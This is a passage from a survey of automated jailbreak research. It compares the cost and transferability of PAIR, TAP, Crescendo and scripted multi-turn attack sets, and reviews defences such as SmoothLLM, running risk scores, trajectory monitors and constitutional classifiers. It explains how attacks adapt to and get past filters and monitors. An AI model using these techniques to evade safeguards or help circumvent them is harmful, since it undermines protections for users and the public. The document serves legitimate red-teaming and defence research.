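The extra calls may not be worth paying for. He and colleagues also tested an attack that has no attacker model and instead resends a request with random changes. Averaged over the five targets, it succeeded on 81% of goals with 42.5 target calls per goal, while PAIR succeeded on 61% with 47.8. On GPT-4o, though, PAIR succeeded more often (78.5% against 54.5%) with fewer than half as many calls. A stronger attacker model might also have improved PAIR's results, at a higher price per call.

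The number of queries used on failed attempts rises quickly as targets improve. In Franco's tests on Opus 4.8, each PAIR success could have taken as many as 1,250 queries (96 ÷ 0.0766), although false successes must have ended many runs early.

### Why a single attack is cheap

The published costs for one goal are low. Chao and colleagues reported that PAIR took 34 seconds and about $0.026 to find a jailbreak for Vicuna. It used 366 MB of memory and no GPU, because the models ran on other companies' servers. By comparison, GCG needed 1.8 hours on a high-end GPU for its 256,000 queries. Mehrotra and colleagues reported that TAP cost less than $3 per goal on each of six commercial models, with GPT-4 as the evaluator.

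Those figures date from 2023 and 2024, and Vicuna was an unusually easy target. If $0.026 covered the ten queries in an average successful run, each query cost about a quarter of a cent, including the attacker and judge calls. PAIR needed about 2,200 queries per success on Llama-2, which would have cost nearly $6 at the same rate.

More recent attacks cost similar amounts. *AMT-X* (2026) reports $0.067 per multi-turn attack, with 31% spent on the attacker model, the rest on the targets, and no separate entry for a judge. That figure comes from about 42 attacks in a favourable test, where the median success took two turns. *AutoRISE* (2026) reports $0.07 per jailbreak in one run and $0.29 in another, at list prices from early 2026. Judges accounted for most of the spending in both runs because three of them read every prompt and reply. The totals are estimates because the researchers inferred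 token counts from text length and used GPT-4o's prices for two models without public ones.

API bills can also leave out the cost of hardware. *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* lists one attacker model at $0 because the researchers ran it on their own GPU. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran everything on their own hardware and report GPU time instead. Testing PAIR on 200 goals with up to ten steps each took 0.5 to 1 GPU-hours, or 9 to 18 seconds per goal. GCG took 3 to 10 GPU-hours with the same number of steps, though its original version uses far more steps.

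PAIR's computational advantage over GCG depends on the target's size. On Qwen2.5-7B, GCG needed about ten times as much computation as PAIR to succeed on half the goals. On the 0.5B version, it needed only 1.3 times as much. GCG runs 128 candidate suffixes through the target at every step, so its computation grows with the target's size, whereas PAIR's attacker and judge use the same amount for any target. Only the comparison is useful here, because some of the reported totals are smaller than the amount the formula gives for a single judge call.

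Counting the computation shows that one GCG iteration takes more than one PAIR iteration, except on very small targets. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) suggests the opposite, but infers this from how much its own metric, which penalises extra steps, lowered PAIR's score. That is weaker evidence than a direct count.

Automated attacks are also cheap compared with hiring human testers. Ha and colleagues describe multi-turn attacks by human experts as slow and expensive at scale. At the prices above, the cost of one hour of a professional tester's time would pay for many automated conversations.

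The cost of these attacks does little to deter someone who wants one piece of restricted content. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that developers should try to make attacks too expensive to be worthwhile, even if they can't prevent all of them. A successful attack costs only a few cents to a few dollars, so the cost would have to rise a great deal. The risk of losing an account may deter attackers more than the cost does.

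### Why large test sets and training sets cost more

A developer or researcher usually needs many attacks. For $G$ goals, $M$ targets, $r$ runs per goal, $R$ rounds per run and $k$ calls per round, the maximum number of calls is

$$G \times M \times r \times R \times k.$$

Doubling any of these factors doubles the total. A tester can't avoid the factor $M$ by attacking one model and reusing those attacks on the others, because an attack that works on one model often fails on another.

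Cost has limited what researchers tested. Russinovich and colleagues compared Crescendo with other attacks on only GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro, citing high computing and API costs. When they tested Crescendo on five models, they saved money by using 12 AdvBench goals instead of 50. With ten runs of ten rounds, that reduced the maximum from 125,000 calls to 30,000. Crescendo achieved each goal at least 20% of the time, but 12 goals are too few to show much about how the models differ.

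At the 2026 prices above, the full test on 50 goals would cost a few dozen dollars per target with Qwen3.5-397B in every role and several hundred with Opus 4.7. The target's part in the 500 ten-turn conversations would cost up to $11 with Qwen and $126 with Opus. The three judges would make up to 15,000 calls. At 2,000 input tokens per call, as in the PAIR experiments by Ehghaghi and colleagues, their input would cost up to another $12 with Qwen or $150 with Opus. The attacker's calls and the judges' written verdicts would add to this. Zhang and colleagues tested 21 models, and a test of that breadth would cost nearly $6,000 at Opus 4.7's prices, before counting the attacker.

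*Pattern Enhanced Multi-Turn Jailbreaking* (2025) reports about $600 in API costs for testing 300 goals with five styles of conversation on 12 models. That works out to 18,000 conversations at about three cents each. The judge was GPT-3.5, an old and inexpensive model, but it still accounted for 60–70% of the spending because it had to read every reply, more than 72,000 in all. Developing the method cost another $150.

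Training sets can be larger still. *X-Teaming* (2025) describes a set of 30,695 conversations, built from 10,000 harmful requests, for teaching models to refuse multi-turn attacks. The researchers generated two to five plans for each request and ran them against three commercial and open models. The conversations averaged 5.10 turns, or about 157,000 turns in total.

With the message lengths from the earlier example, a five-turn conversation has 5,750 input tokens and 2,500 output tokens. The target's part of 30,695 such conversations would cost about $2,800 with Opus 4.7 and $250 with Qwen3.5-397B. These figures leave out the attacker, the judge, the failed attempts, and the calls to a model that replaced each harmful reply with a refusal before the researchers used the conversations for training. A large developer can easily pay such sums, but a small research group may not be able to repeat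 the work for every new model. Training an attacker model in advance moves much of the cost to the training stage. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) estimates that, for prompt injection, this stage can take 10,000 queries and cost more than $100 for a target such as GPT-5.

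## Whether recorded attacks can be reused on other models

A tester could record successful attacks and send them to other models instead of generating new ones. This is simple with PAIR and TAP, because a finished attack is a single prompt. It is harder with Crescendo, because a later message may refer to an answer that the new model never gave.

### Why conversations are harder to replay

Suppose a user asks a model for three ways to keep bread fresh, and its second suggestion is to freeze the loaf in slices. The user then asks for a short note to flatmates about "the second one" and gets a note about freezing bread. Another model sent the same two messages may suggest a linen bag second, and its note will then be about linen bags. If that model answers in a paragraph instead of a list, the second message may make no sense. A single prompt asking for a note about freezing sliced bread would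 mean the same thing to both models.

A recorded Crescendo attack can fail in the same way, and it can also fail when the new model refuses a request. A live attack would backtrack, but a simple replay leaves the refusal in the conversation and sends the next message, which may be a request to expand on the answer the model just declined to give.

A tester can keep the references intact by replaying the first model's answers along with the user's messages, so that the new model writes only the last reply. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) used this approach with a multi-turn attack called SpeakEasy, and the recorded conversations worked about as well on other models as on the model that had written the answers. This result covers only one attack. The approach also needs an interface that lets the user supply the model's earlier replies, which ordinary chat websites don't offer. Because the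 new model has no chance to refuse earlier in the conversation, a success shows only that it will complete such a conversation, not that an attacker could have got that far with it.

### Transfer tests from 2023 and 2024

The designers of all three methods tested transfer, on models that are now obsolete. PAIR's designers took the prompts that had worked on GPT-4 or Vicuna and sent them to their other targets. The last column shows how PAIR did when it searched for new prompts on each target:

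| New target | Prompts from GPT-4 that worked | Prompts from Vicuna that worked | Goals achieved by a new search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 71% | – | 88% |
| GPT-3.5 | 65% | 52% | 51% |
| Gemini-Pro | 44% | 25% | 73% |
| GPT-4 | – | 27% | 48% |
| Llama-2 | 2% | 1% | 4% |
| Claude-1 | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| Claude-2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On GPT-3.5, reused prompts would have achieved fewer goals than a new search, even though their success rates are higher. Those rates count only the goals PAIR had already achieved on the original model. PAIR achieved 48 of the 100 goals on GPT-4, and 65% of those prompts worked on GPT-3.5, which is about 31 goals. A new search achieved 51. The 88 prompts from Vicuna would have achieved about 46, so an attacker could have got most of the benefit of a new search on GPT-3.5 with one query per goal. On Gemini-Pro, either collection would have achieved only about 22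 goals, compared with 73 for a new search.

Prompts transferred more easily from a well-protected model to a weakly protected one than in the other direction. Of the prompts that worked on GPT-4, 71% also worked on Vicuna, but only 27% of those that worked on Vicuna also worked on GPT-4. A prompt just good enough for Vicuna will often be too crude for GPT-4. PAIR's designers think its prompts transfer because they use ordinary language and exploit weaknesses shared by models trained on similar data.

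TAP's designers ran a similar test. Their attack had succeeded on 45 of 50 goals with GPT-4, and they sent those 45 prompts to eight other models:

| New target | Prompts that worked, out of 45 | Share | Goals achieved by a new search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31 | 69% | 94% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 29 | 64% | 84% |
| Vicuna | 29 | 64% | 98% |
| Gemini Pro | 28 | 62% | 96% |
| GPT-3.5 | 25 | 56% | 76% |
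| PaLM-2 | 12 | 27% | 98% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 5 | 11% | 60% |
| Llama-2 | 0 | 0% | 4% |

Recorded prompts can make a model look safer than it is. A new TAP search against PaLM-2 succeeded on 98% of goals, or 70% according to human labels, while only 27% of the 45 recorded GPT-4 jailbreaks worked on it. Judged by those recorded prompts alone, PaLM-2 looks much safer than GPT-4 Turbo.

TAP's prompts transferred to other models no better than PAIR's. In the same experiment, 19 of the 30 PAIR prompts that succeeded on GPT-4 also worked on GPT-4 Turbo, almost the same share as for TAP. Seven of the 30 worked on Claude 3 Opus, while fewer than seven of TAP's 45 did. PAIR had probably succeeded on easier goals, which would make its prompts seem more transferable than they are.

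The Crescendo paper reports a test that replayed questions from successful conversations on GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro. The questions were left unchanged even when they referred to another model's answers, and the paper treats the results as a lower bound. The replays worked on most of the 15 goals, but less well than questions written for the target. They succeeded at least 90% of the time on both models for one election misinformation goal. For others, including explicit content and an extremist manifesto, the success rate was close to zero.

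The length of the conversations may explain some of this range. The quickest success on the election goal took one or two turns on all five models the designers tested, so there was little conversation to reproduce. Explicit content took at least four turns on Gemini-Pro, seven on GPT-4 and ten on Claude 3 Opus. But the manifesto hardly transferred, even though it took only two or three turns on the models that produced it. It may have been a harder goal, where any mismatch between the recorded questions and the new model's answers was enough to cause a refusal.

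### Ready-made sets of conversations

Researchers have published large sets of multi-turn attacks that anyone can send to a new model. Three of them differ mainly in who or what wrote the messages:

| Set | Conversations | How the researchers obtained them | Distinct goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHJ (2024) | 537 | People attacked protected models | 406 |
| RedQueen (2024) | 56,000 | 1,400 harmful actions inserted into 40 templates | 656 |
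| MultiBreak (2026) | 10,389 | Language models wrote scripts, which the researchers filtered | 2,665 |

The last column comes from the MultiBreak paper, which counts goals with similar meanings only once. By that count, fewer than half of RedQueen's 1,400 actions are distinct.

MHJ stands for Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) gave experienced testers up to 30 minutes per goal to jailbreak versions of Llama-3-8B with added defences. If the first tester succeeded only partly, another started from scratch. Human reviewers and GPT-4o then checked the successes. One of the defended models, Cygnet, had resisted every automated attack in its designers' own tests, but the human testers jailbroke it on 70.4% of 240 HarmBench goals. The comparison is not exact because the human and automated attacks had different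 limits.

The released set contains 2,912 prompts, all from conversations in which the jailbreak succeeded. To reduce the risk of misuse, the researchers left out many goals involving biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and deleted all the models' replies. Anyone who replays MHJ therefore has only the human prompts, which may refer to the missing replies.

RedQueen avoids this problem because its messages were not written in response to a particular model. Jiang, Aggarwal and colleagues (*Red Queen*, 2024) had a language model write scenarios that disguise the purpose of a request, and expanded them into versions of different lengths. They inserted each of the 1,400 actions into all 40 scenarios. The average success rate across the multi-turn versions ranged from 20% on Llama-3-8B to 82% on GPT-4o. The largest model in each family was usually more vulnerable than the smallest, partly because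 small models sometimes failed to follow the scenario and wrote meaningless plans.

The 56,000 conversations use only 40 scenarios, so a model that learns to recognise those scenarios can refuse every conversation, whatever action it contains. Jiang and colleagues trained three Llama models on 11,200 examples from the set and tested them on other examples. The attacks' success rate fell from 50.2% to 0.1% on the largest model and to just over 1% on the other two. The test examples used the same scenarios as the training examples, so the result doesn't show how the models would handle scenarios they had not seen.

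### How MultiBreak's scripts were selected

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiBreak*, wanted a set as large as RedQueen's but less repetitive. They started with five multi-turn datasets and nine lists of single harmful requests. After removing near-duplicates and requests that weren't really harmful, they had 2,201 conversations and 3,010 goals. They then repeated this process:

1. They fine-tuned three open models on the successful conversations, to serve as script writers.
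2. For each remaining goal, a script writer produced conversations with two to six user messages, without seeing any replies.
3. They sent the scripts to several open models and had automated judges assess the results.
4. They kept scripts that worked reliably, had another model rewrite the ones with mixed results, and discarded the rest.
5. They added the successes to the training data and removed the goals they had achieved.

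A script's score is the share of model-judge pairs that count it as a success. If $V$ is the set of target models, $J$ the set of judges, and $j(c, v)$ is 1 when judge $j$ accepts the result of script $c$ on model $v$, the score is

$$a(c) = \frac{1}{|V|\,|J|}\sum_{v \in V}\sum_{j \in J} j(c,v).$$

Song and colleagues kept a script if it scored at least 0.75 and stayed close enough to the original goal. A script with a lower score went to the rewriter if the standard deviation of its results was at least 0.2. For yes-or-no results, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{a(1-a)}$, where $a$ is the share of successes. Four models and two judges gave eight results per script, and even one success in eight gives a standard deviation of 0.33, so the rewriter received almost every lower-scoring script that had worked at least once.

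The finished scripts were more successful than those in older sets, but the size of the difference depends heavily on the judge. These are the shares of conversations that succeeded on the first try:

| Target | Judge | MultiBreak | MHJ | RedQueen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Llama Guard | 83.3% | 29.3% | 18.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GPT-4o-mini | 26.6% | 4.8% | 2.9% |
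| GPT-4.1-mini | Llama Guard | 74.8% | 40.2% | 6.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini | 80.4% | 70.1% | 58.2% |

The abstract reports a lead of 54 percentage points over the next-best set, which is the result on the DeepSeek model with Llama Guard as the judge. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, CoSafe, another fixed set, came within about three points. Human labels agreed more with Llama Guard on the DeepSeek model and more with the GPT judge on GPT-4.1-mini, so neither judge is better for the whole table.

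Success also varied by topic. Across five targets, more than three quarters of the scripts seeking risky medical or financial advice succeeded, compared with about 60% in the least successful categories. Song and colleagues also found that the advantage of multi-turn scripts over single prompts grew with the number of turns. In one category, the success rate of six-turn scripts was 44.8 percentage points higher than that of single prompts. However, the single prompts came from a different attack method, so the gap isn't due to the number of turns alone.

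MultiBreak's success rates are high partly because the researchers kept only scripts that had succeeded. When they used their script writers on 50 new goals without filtering the results, scripts of two to six messages succeeded 15–21% of the time on three open models. The finished set scored 27–83% on the same models, depending on the judge. The researchers chose new goals unlike the old ones, which may also explain some of the gap.

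The scripts nevertheless worked on commercial models that had not been used to select them. Feng and colleagues argue that attacks planned in advance transfer poorly because the attacker cannot see the target's replies. MultiBreak suggests that selection can make up for much of this disadvantage. A script that works on several models is unlikely to depend on any one model's exact answers. Song and colleagues also had GPT-4.1-mini rate how naturally the conversations flowed, and their scripts scored about as well as conversations from an attack that reads each reply.

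### Turning a conversation into one prompt

M2S, short for multi-turn to single-turn, offers another way around missing replies. Ha and colleagues combined the user's messages from each MHJ conversation into one prompt, using three fixed formats. The target answers all the messages at once, so any reference to an earlier answer points to something in the same response. The table shows the share of the 537 conversations that succeeded:

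| Target | Original conversation | Each format alone | At least one of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2–85.8% | 89.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 67.0% | 59.2–63.1% | 70.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 80.1% | 86.8–88.8% | 95.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.5% | 83.2–88.6% | 95.5% |

The paper emphasises the last column, which gives M2S three tries and the original conversation one. Of the 12 combinations of format and model, six did better than the original and six did worse, and the average gain was less than two points. The judge also read only the last reply of each original conversation, whereas the single response to an M2S prompt covered every message.

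The judge scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, and Ha and colleagues counted 0.25 or higher as a success. If only a perfect score counts, the conversations did better than the single prompts in ten of the 12 combinations. On GPT-4o-mini, 31.7% of the conversations received a perfect score, compared with 15.6–22.9% of the single prompts. Combining the messages into single prompts usually preserved some harmful content but produced fewer complete answers.

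Llama Guard, used as a filter, also caught the single prompts more often, passing 66.1% of the conversations as safe but only 57–59% of the prompts in each format. Certain tactics, such as asking a model to continue after it has refused, need a real exchange because the model has not refused anything yet when it receives a single prompt.

Jiang and colleagues made a similar comparison by combining the messages of their three-turn scenarios into a single prompt. The three-turn version did better on seven of ten models, including GPT-4o, where it succeeded 87.6% of the time compared with 64.7% for the single prompt. On Llama-3-8B, the single prompt did better, with 36.8% compared with 13.4% for three turns. The effect of turning an attack into a single prompt therefore depends on both the attack and the target.

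In the M2S experiment, the original MHJ conversations succeeded 67–89% of the time on four ordinary models, although people had written them for other models and the recorded replies were missing. The original targets had extra defences, so this fits the PAIR results, where attacks transferred more easily from stronger models to weaker ones. It also shows that a recorded conversation can still work without the recorded replies.

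### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

Running a fixed set of attacks takes less compute than generating new ones for every model, and other researchers can repeat the test with exactly the same messages. It also makes comparisons easier. If a developer tests two versions of a model with new Crescendo attacks, one version may do better because the attacker happened to ask it weaker questions. With a fixed set, both versions receive the same questions, although their replies and the judge's verdicts can still vary.

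A fixed set of scripts can succeed more often than a response-dependent attack that is allowed few attempts. Song and colleagues gave X-Teaming and ActorBreaker one attempt per goal on GPT-4.1-mini. X-Teaming succeeded on 49.9% of goals and ActorBreaker on 38.0%, while 71.0% of MultiBreak's scripts succeeded. But MultiBreak's scripts had been selected beforehand, and the other two attacks normally make several attempts.

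The disadvantage is that an attacker doesn't have to use the recorded messages. Let $F$ be the attacks in a fixed set, $A$ all the attacks that someone could write, and $s_g(a)$ the probability that attack $a$ achieves goal $g$. Since $F$ is part of $A$,

$$\max_{a \in F} s_g(a) \le \max_{a \in A} s_g(a).$$

A recorded attack that works shows that the model is vulnerable to it, but if every recorded attack fails, the best new one may still succeed. Several experiments have measured the gap between recorded attacks and the best new one, which the formula doesn't give.

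*Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) tested two guards on HarmBench against adaptive jailbreak attacks. A guard that stopped nearly all attempts by a fixed attack failed in about a third of episodes when the attacker could adapt. The fixed and adaptive attacks may have differed in other ways, so adaptation may not explain the whole increase.

The largest gap between fixed and adaptive attacks comes from prompt injection. Nasr and colleagues examined MetaSecAlign, a defence whose designers had reported a 2% attack success rate on a fixed benchmark. When they searched for attacks against this defence, they succeeded 96% of the time. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful fixed and adaptive attacks on each of a range of defences, and found a smaller difference. The average success rate rose from 21.7% to 41.8%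 on Qwen3-4B and by 11.5 points on Llama-3.1-8B. MetaSecAlign was one of the defences tested, but no adaptive attack on it succeeded more than half the time. Adaptive tests can therefore also underestimate the danger if the attacker is too weak or has too small a budget.

Public sets also lose value when developers train models on them, either deliberately or by collecting them with other text from the web. A model's score will then improve even if it remains vulnerable to new attacks. RedQueen's near-zero results after training show how large this improvement can be.

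Researchers can replace old attack sets with new ones. Song and colleagues reran their process with a newer open model, gpt-oss-20b, as the only target, and obtained 880 new scripts. With Llama Guard as the judge, these succeeded against GPT-5 32.4% of the time, compared with 8.7% for MHJ and 0.9% for RedQueen. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rates were much closer, at 54.9%, 42.2% and 51.1%. A developer who relied on RedQueen and Llama Guard would have concluded that GPT-5 resisted almost every multi-turn attack, but either the newer set or the other judge would have suggested otherwise.

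## Defences against attacks that adapt

PAIR, TAP and Crescendo all repeat a loop of prompt, reply and verdict. The attacker reads any refusal that a defence produces, and can write the next prompt to avoid it. Defences interrupt the loop at different points:

| Where the defence acts | What it changes in the loop |
|---|---|
| The model's training | The target refuses prompts it would otherwise answer |
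| The prompt | The target reads a reminder of its rules along with the attacker's message |
| A filter on single messages or replies | The prompt never reaches the target, or the reply never reaches the attacker |
| A monitor of the whole conversation | The target stops answering once the messages together suggest an attack |
| Limits on accounts and retries | The attacker runs out of tries |

A filter that checks each message separately works better against PAIR and TAP than against Crescendo, because each PAIR or TAP prompt contains the whole request. A filter on replies can also catch Crescendo, since the target has to write the restricted content at some point, however mild the question.

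### Early tests

PAIR's designers tried two defences that work on a single prompt. SmoothLLM makes several copies of the prompt, changes some characters in each at random, and answers according to the majority of the results. In this test it made ten copies and changed 10% of the characters. A perplexity filter rejects text that a language model finds improbable. These are the shares of goals that each attack achieved:

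| Attack | Defence | Vicuna | Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | None | 88% | 4% | 51% | 48% |
| PAIR | SmoothLLM | 39% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| PAIR | Perplexity filter | 81% | 3% | 17% | 40% |
| GCG | None | 56% | 2% | 57% | 4% |
| GCG | SmoothLLM | 5% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| GCG | Perplexity filter | 3% | 0% | 1% | 0% |

Both defences stopped nearly all of GCG's gibberish suffixes, which a few changed characters can break. More of PAIR's ordinary-language prompts survived.

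The test made both defences look stronger against PAIR than they were. The researchers found the prompts by attacking undefended models and then sent them to the defended ones. PAIR received no replies from the defended models, so it could not rewrite the prompts that failed. The 25% for GPT-4 with SmoothLLM is therefore the share of goals for which an old prompt still worked, and a new search could have succeeded on more.

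TAP achieved 84% of goals on GPT-4 behind Llama Guard, compared with 90% without it. The difference is three goals out of 50, less than the variation between some reruns of the same attack. Llama Guard may have helped so little because it is a weak judge, which missed 47% of jailbreaks in the comparison with human labels. Repeated attempts can make such a filter much less effective, since only one harmful reply has to get through. If Llama Guard catches each harmful reply with probability 0.53, independently of the others, an attacker who obtains three gets at least one past it 85% of the time.

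The Crescendo paper tested two prompt defences, Self-Reminder and Goal Prioritization, which helped on only some tasks. A reminder to refuse harmful requests does little when each message looks harmless.

### Letting the attack respond to the defence

The easiest test for a defence to pass is a replay of recorded attack prompts. A live attack, in which the attacker sees each refusal and tries something else, is harder to withstand. In the most demanding test, the attacker also knows how the defence works and has time to design an attack against it. Real attackers are often in this position, because researchers publish their defences and anyone can probe a commercial system.

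In 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against attacks that adapt. The defences included added prompts, extra training, filters and hidden checks that the attacker was not supposed to know about. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Only some of the defences target jailbreaks; most target prompt injection.

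Attacks designed for RPO, a jailbreak defence that adds an optimised safety prompt, succeeded on at least 96% of HarmBench goals. Those designed for circuit breakers, which had already failed to stop about half of Crescendo's runs, succeeded on every goal. Three of the four prompt-injection filters let through more than 90% of attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%.

Knowing how a defence works can help an attacker. Automated attacks on MELON, a prompt-injection defence, succeeded 76% of the time without any information about it and 95% of the time with information about its design. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants in a public competition collectively succeeded in all of them.

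These figures apply to a determined attacker with a large computing budget. The automated attacks on the filters also received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which a commercial provider would normally keep secret. The rates therefore don't estimate how often an ordinary customer would succeed, and they can't be used to rank the defences because the tests used different benchmarks. They show that a low success rate on old attacks is very weak evidence of security. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can never prove a defence robust, and can at best show that someone tried hard to break it and failed. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

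### A running risk score

Crescendo's messages look more suspicious together than separately, so several recent defences read the whole conversation. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, describe one that gives each conversation a running risk score. A language model makes three judgments from written instructions, so THRD needs no training of its own:

- How risky is the latest message, on a scale from 1 to 5?
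- Do the messages so far form a progression towards something harmful?
- Could the target's last reply help someone cause harm?

Let $R_i$ be the rating of message $i$. Let $h$ be 1 if the conversation up to the previous turn looked harmful, and $r$ be 1 if the previous reply could have helped an attacker. Both are otherwise 0. With constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, the score is

$$F_i = R_i + \left(1 - \frac{R_i - 1}{4}\right)\gamma\sqrt{\alpha h + \beta r}.$$

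The bracket gives the history full weight when the latest message looks harmless and no weight when that message already has the highest rating. THRD also raises the score if it has not fallen over the last three turns. The target answers normally up to a score of 2, answers under safety instructions from there up to 3.5, and refuses above that. After one refusal, it refuses every later message in the conversation.

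Suppose a suspicious history makes the last term, $\gamma\sqrt{\alpha h + \beta r}$, equal to 2. A message with a rating of 3 then scores $3 + 0.5 \times 2 = 4$, and the target refuses. After an innocent history, the same message would score 3 and get a careful answer.

Ma and colleagues tested THRD on two small open models. The attacks were X-Teaming and Tempest, which explores a tree of conversations. For comparison, they applied two single-prompt defences, PROACT and SAGE, separately at each turn. The attack columns show success rates on HarmBench goals:

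| Target | Defence | X-Teaming | Tempest | Innocent prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 100% | 84.3% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PROACT | 63.5% | 2.6% | 19.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SAGE | 86.2% | 4.9% | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | THRD | 4.0% | 2.1% | 12.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 86.7% | 84.7% | 16.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | PROACT | 47.4% | 2.4% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | SAGE | 17.5% | 6.7% | 99.6% |
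| Llama-3-8B | THRD | 1.6% | 0.6% | 18.8% |

The single-prompt defences also stopped nearly all of Tempest's attacks, so only the X-Teaming results suggest that reading the history helps. An ablation supports this, since removing the analysis of the history raised X-Teaming's success rate on Llama-3-8B from 1.6% to 26.1%. Removing the rating of the latest message had almost the same effect, so the defence needs both.

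The order of the earlier messages seems to matter much less than their content. When the researchers shuffled these messages, Tempest's success rate rose from 0.7% to 1.3% on one model and from 0.8% to 1.2% on the other. With only 100 goals, differences that small may be due to chance.

THRD refused only 18% of X-Teaming's attacks on Qwen and 29% of those on Llama at the first turn, and most of the rest at the second. Ma and colleagues infer that attackers make their first message look harmless. The score's design may also contribute, because the history can't add to it before the second turn.

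#### False alarms and forgotten refusals

The last column of the table comes from XSTest, a set of single, harmless prompts that contain alarming words. The column doesn't show how often THRD would interrupt a long harmless conversation, where the history and the permanent refusal matter most. If each turn had a 2% chance of a false alarm, for example, a ten-turn conversation would have an 18% chance of ending in permanent refusal.

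THRD is also slow. On one consumer graphics card, its checks took about 15 seconds per turn with Qwen and 22 with Llama, which adds two and a half to almost four minutes to a ten-turn conversation. Most of the delay comes from analysing the history.

Permanent refusal works only if the provider keeps its own record of refused conversations, because backtracking deletes the refused exchange. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that attacks designed against THRD may succeed more often. Until someone tests such attacks, the low attack success rates reported for THRD are comparable to the near-zero rates reported for the 12 defences before anyone attacked them properly.

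### Predicting an attack from the path of a conversation

A monitor would be more useful if it could recognise an attack before the target wrote anything harmful. In *PSYCHOPASS*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) looked for early signs of an attack in how a conversation moves between topics. They converted each message into a list of numbers that represents its words or meaning, so a conversation becomes a path through a space. They then measured properties of the path, such as its length, its directness and the timing of sudden jumps.

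The researchers trained simple classifiers to tell successful attacks from failed ones, using data from 7,525 automated Crescendo attacks on four models. Each attack had at most eight turns, and 69.6% succeeded. The researchers measured the classifiers' performance with AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier has an AUROC of 1.

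The first classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.99, but almost entirely because of conversation length. Failed attacks continued to the eighth turn, while successful ones stopped after 3.3 turns on average. When the researchers compared only the first six turns of conversations that lasted at least that long, AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70.

They estimate the contribution of length with a standard model from signal detection theory, in which the scores for successes and failures follow two bell curves a distance $d$ apart, measured in standard deviations. Then

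$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt 2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.991 corresponds to $d \approx 3.35$, and 0.70 to $d \approx 0.74$. The shape of the path therefore accounts for $(0.74/3.35)^2 \approx 5\%$ of the squared distance, and length for the other 95%.

The weaker signal appeared early, with an AUROC of 0.61 from the first two turns alone. Llama Guard, applied to the same conversations, did no better than guessing when the researchers hid the last two of the six turns. But Llama Guard was trained to detect harmful content, not to predict whether an attack would succeed, so the comparison favours the new classifier.

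The six-turn sample also leaves out most of the successful attacks. Of its 2,926 conversations, 21.9% succeeded, or about 640 of the roughly 5,240 successes in the full set. The results therefore cover the slowest eighth of successful attacks. In this sample, only about 30% of the conversations that the classifiers flagged were successes.

More importantly, every conversation in the study was an attack, so the classifiers learned only to distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. The study gives no false alarm rate for innocent conversations and therefore can't show that the method would work as a monitor.

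#### Tests that include innocent conversations

*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector trained to summarise each turn separately and then compare the summaries. This takes less computation than processing the full text together. The detector reached an F1 score of 0.94 on 14,038 conversations. F1 combines the share of attacks a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. The best alternative tested, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.07 lower and had twice the false-alarm rate.

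*Conf-Guard* (2026) combines the human testers' prompts from MHJ with innocent conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with chatbots. The researchers had a model write the replies that MHJ lacks. Because the attacks and the innocent conversations differ in origin as well as intent, a detector might partly learn to recognise the source. A fairer set of innocent conversations would include people, such as nurses, novelists and security engineers, who ask about sensitive subjects over many turns for good reasons.

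Most detectors of this kind give a verdict without a rule that a person can inspect. *SpecGuard* (2026) proposes stating violations as explicit patterns over time that a program can check. An explicit rule makes it easier to see why a monitor stopped a conversation, but it may also be easier to evade.

### Classifiers around commercial models

The best-documented defence on a commercial model is a set of classifiers that Anthropic uses to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier version used one classifier to check the user's prompt and another to check the model's reply without seeing the prompt. Testers got past them by scattering a request through harmless text or by having the model disguise its answer. Both tricks made the model less capable. On a set of hard science questions, one such attack lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74% to 32%,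 and another lowered it to 49%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced this pair with a classifier that reads the reply together with the conversation before it. The classifier checks the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway. The context matters for gradual attacks, because a reply that looks innocent alone may be recognisable as harmful next to the question that produced it.

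Running such a classifier on everything is expensive, so the final system works in two stages. A probe first reads the internal representations that the protected model computes anyway, which costs almost nothing. If its score is high enough, a separate language model also reads the exchange. The system then combines the two scores:

$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

In a month of real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage. The two stages work well together partly because they make different mistakes.

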